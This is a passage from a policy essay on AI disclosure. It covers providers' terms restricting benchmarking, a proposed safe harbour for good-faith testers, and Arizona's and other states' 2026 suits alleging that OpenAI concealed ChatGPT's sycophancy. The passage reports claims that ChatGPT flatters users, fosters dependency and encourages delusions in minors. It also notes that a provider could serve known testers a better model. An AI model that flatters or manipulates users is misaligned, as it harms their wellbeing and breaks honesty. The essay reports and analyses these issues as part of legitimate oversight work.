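Disclosure is of limited use if outsiders aren't allowed to check it. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine model providers they studied have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Of these six, only Cohere mentions benchmarking directly, banning use of its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, and a lawyer could plausibly apply that restriction to some tests. Together AI's terms also ban benchmarking.

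Providers sometimes enforce such terms against competitors. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products, and press reports named benchmarking as one of Anthropic's concerns. This is weak evidence of a threat to academics, who regularly publish tests of these companies' models. The clauses may still deter researchers who cannot risk a legal dispute or the loss of an account, and there would be no public record of the studies they abandoned.

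Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour that would legally protect people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period.

Providers could object that a competitor might fund a seemingly independent study to learn how their models work, that large automated tests use expensive computing capacity, and that tests of safety filters are hard to tell from attacks. Limiting traffic and requiring researchers to name their funders would partly address these concerns. Providers' interest in stopping competitors from copying their models does not justify a ban on publishing error rates.

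The proposed conditions also have drawbacks for testers. If testers had to notify the provider beforehand, the provider could recognise their accounts and give them a better version than other users get. Notifying the provider after the tests but before publication would avoid this and give it a chance to correct mistakes. A strict ban on commercial purposes would exclude paid auditors and businesses that test an update before adopting it, though both may need to compare versions more urgently than academics do.

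### Arizona's suit against OpenAI

Consumer-protection law can also hold a developer responsible for what it does not disclose. On 14 October 2026 Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI in Maricopa County Superior Court. She alleges that it violated the Arizona Consumer Fraud Act, partly by concealing features that make ChatGPT "extraordinarily agreeable" and "uniquely sycophantic", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. She also claims that this design leads people, including minors, to spend more time on ChatGPT and exposes minors to harms that OpenAI did not disclose, such as encouragement of delusions.

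Seven other states sued on the same day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to increase engagement and dependency. According to Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they want civil penalties, damages, profits made from young users who were harmed, and court orders to change how ChatGPT operates. The article notes that no court has established the allegations.

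*States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (McLaughlin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman Eric Porterfield, who said the company had built "industry-leading, age-specific protections" and would add more. He pointed to parental controls, reminders to take a break and safeguards for teenagers. The quoted remarks do not address the charge that OpenAI had concealed ChatGPT's sycophancy.

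Public evidence about the GPT-4o update of April 2025 could help either side. OpenAI's quick admission and its postmortem make it hard to argue that the company concealed that fault for long. But its launch note did not mention flattery, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some employees had concerns before the launch. None of this settles Arizona's broader claim about ChatGPT's design. Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy across the models they tested, which casts some doubt on the word "uniquely" but does not show that ChatGPT was no worse than its competitors.

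A consumer-fraud case could reach changes that the AI-specific laws miss, because it does not depend on whether an update changed the weights or only the system prompt. But it comes long after the harm, and a state has to prove deception in court. It may also make developers more reluctant to publish what they find. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states' complaints cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face attack. To reduce that reluctance, the EU's safety chapter states that a report of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this assurance does not cover a voluntary release note about flattery.
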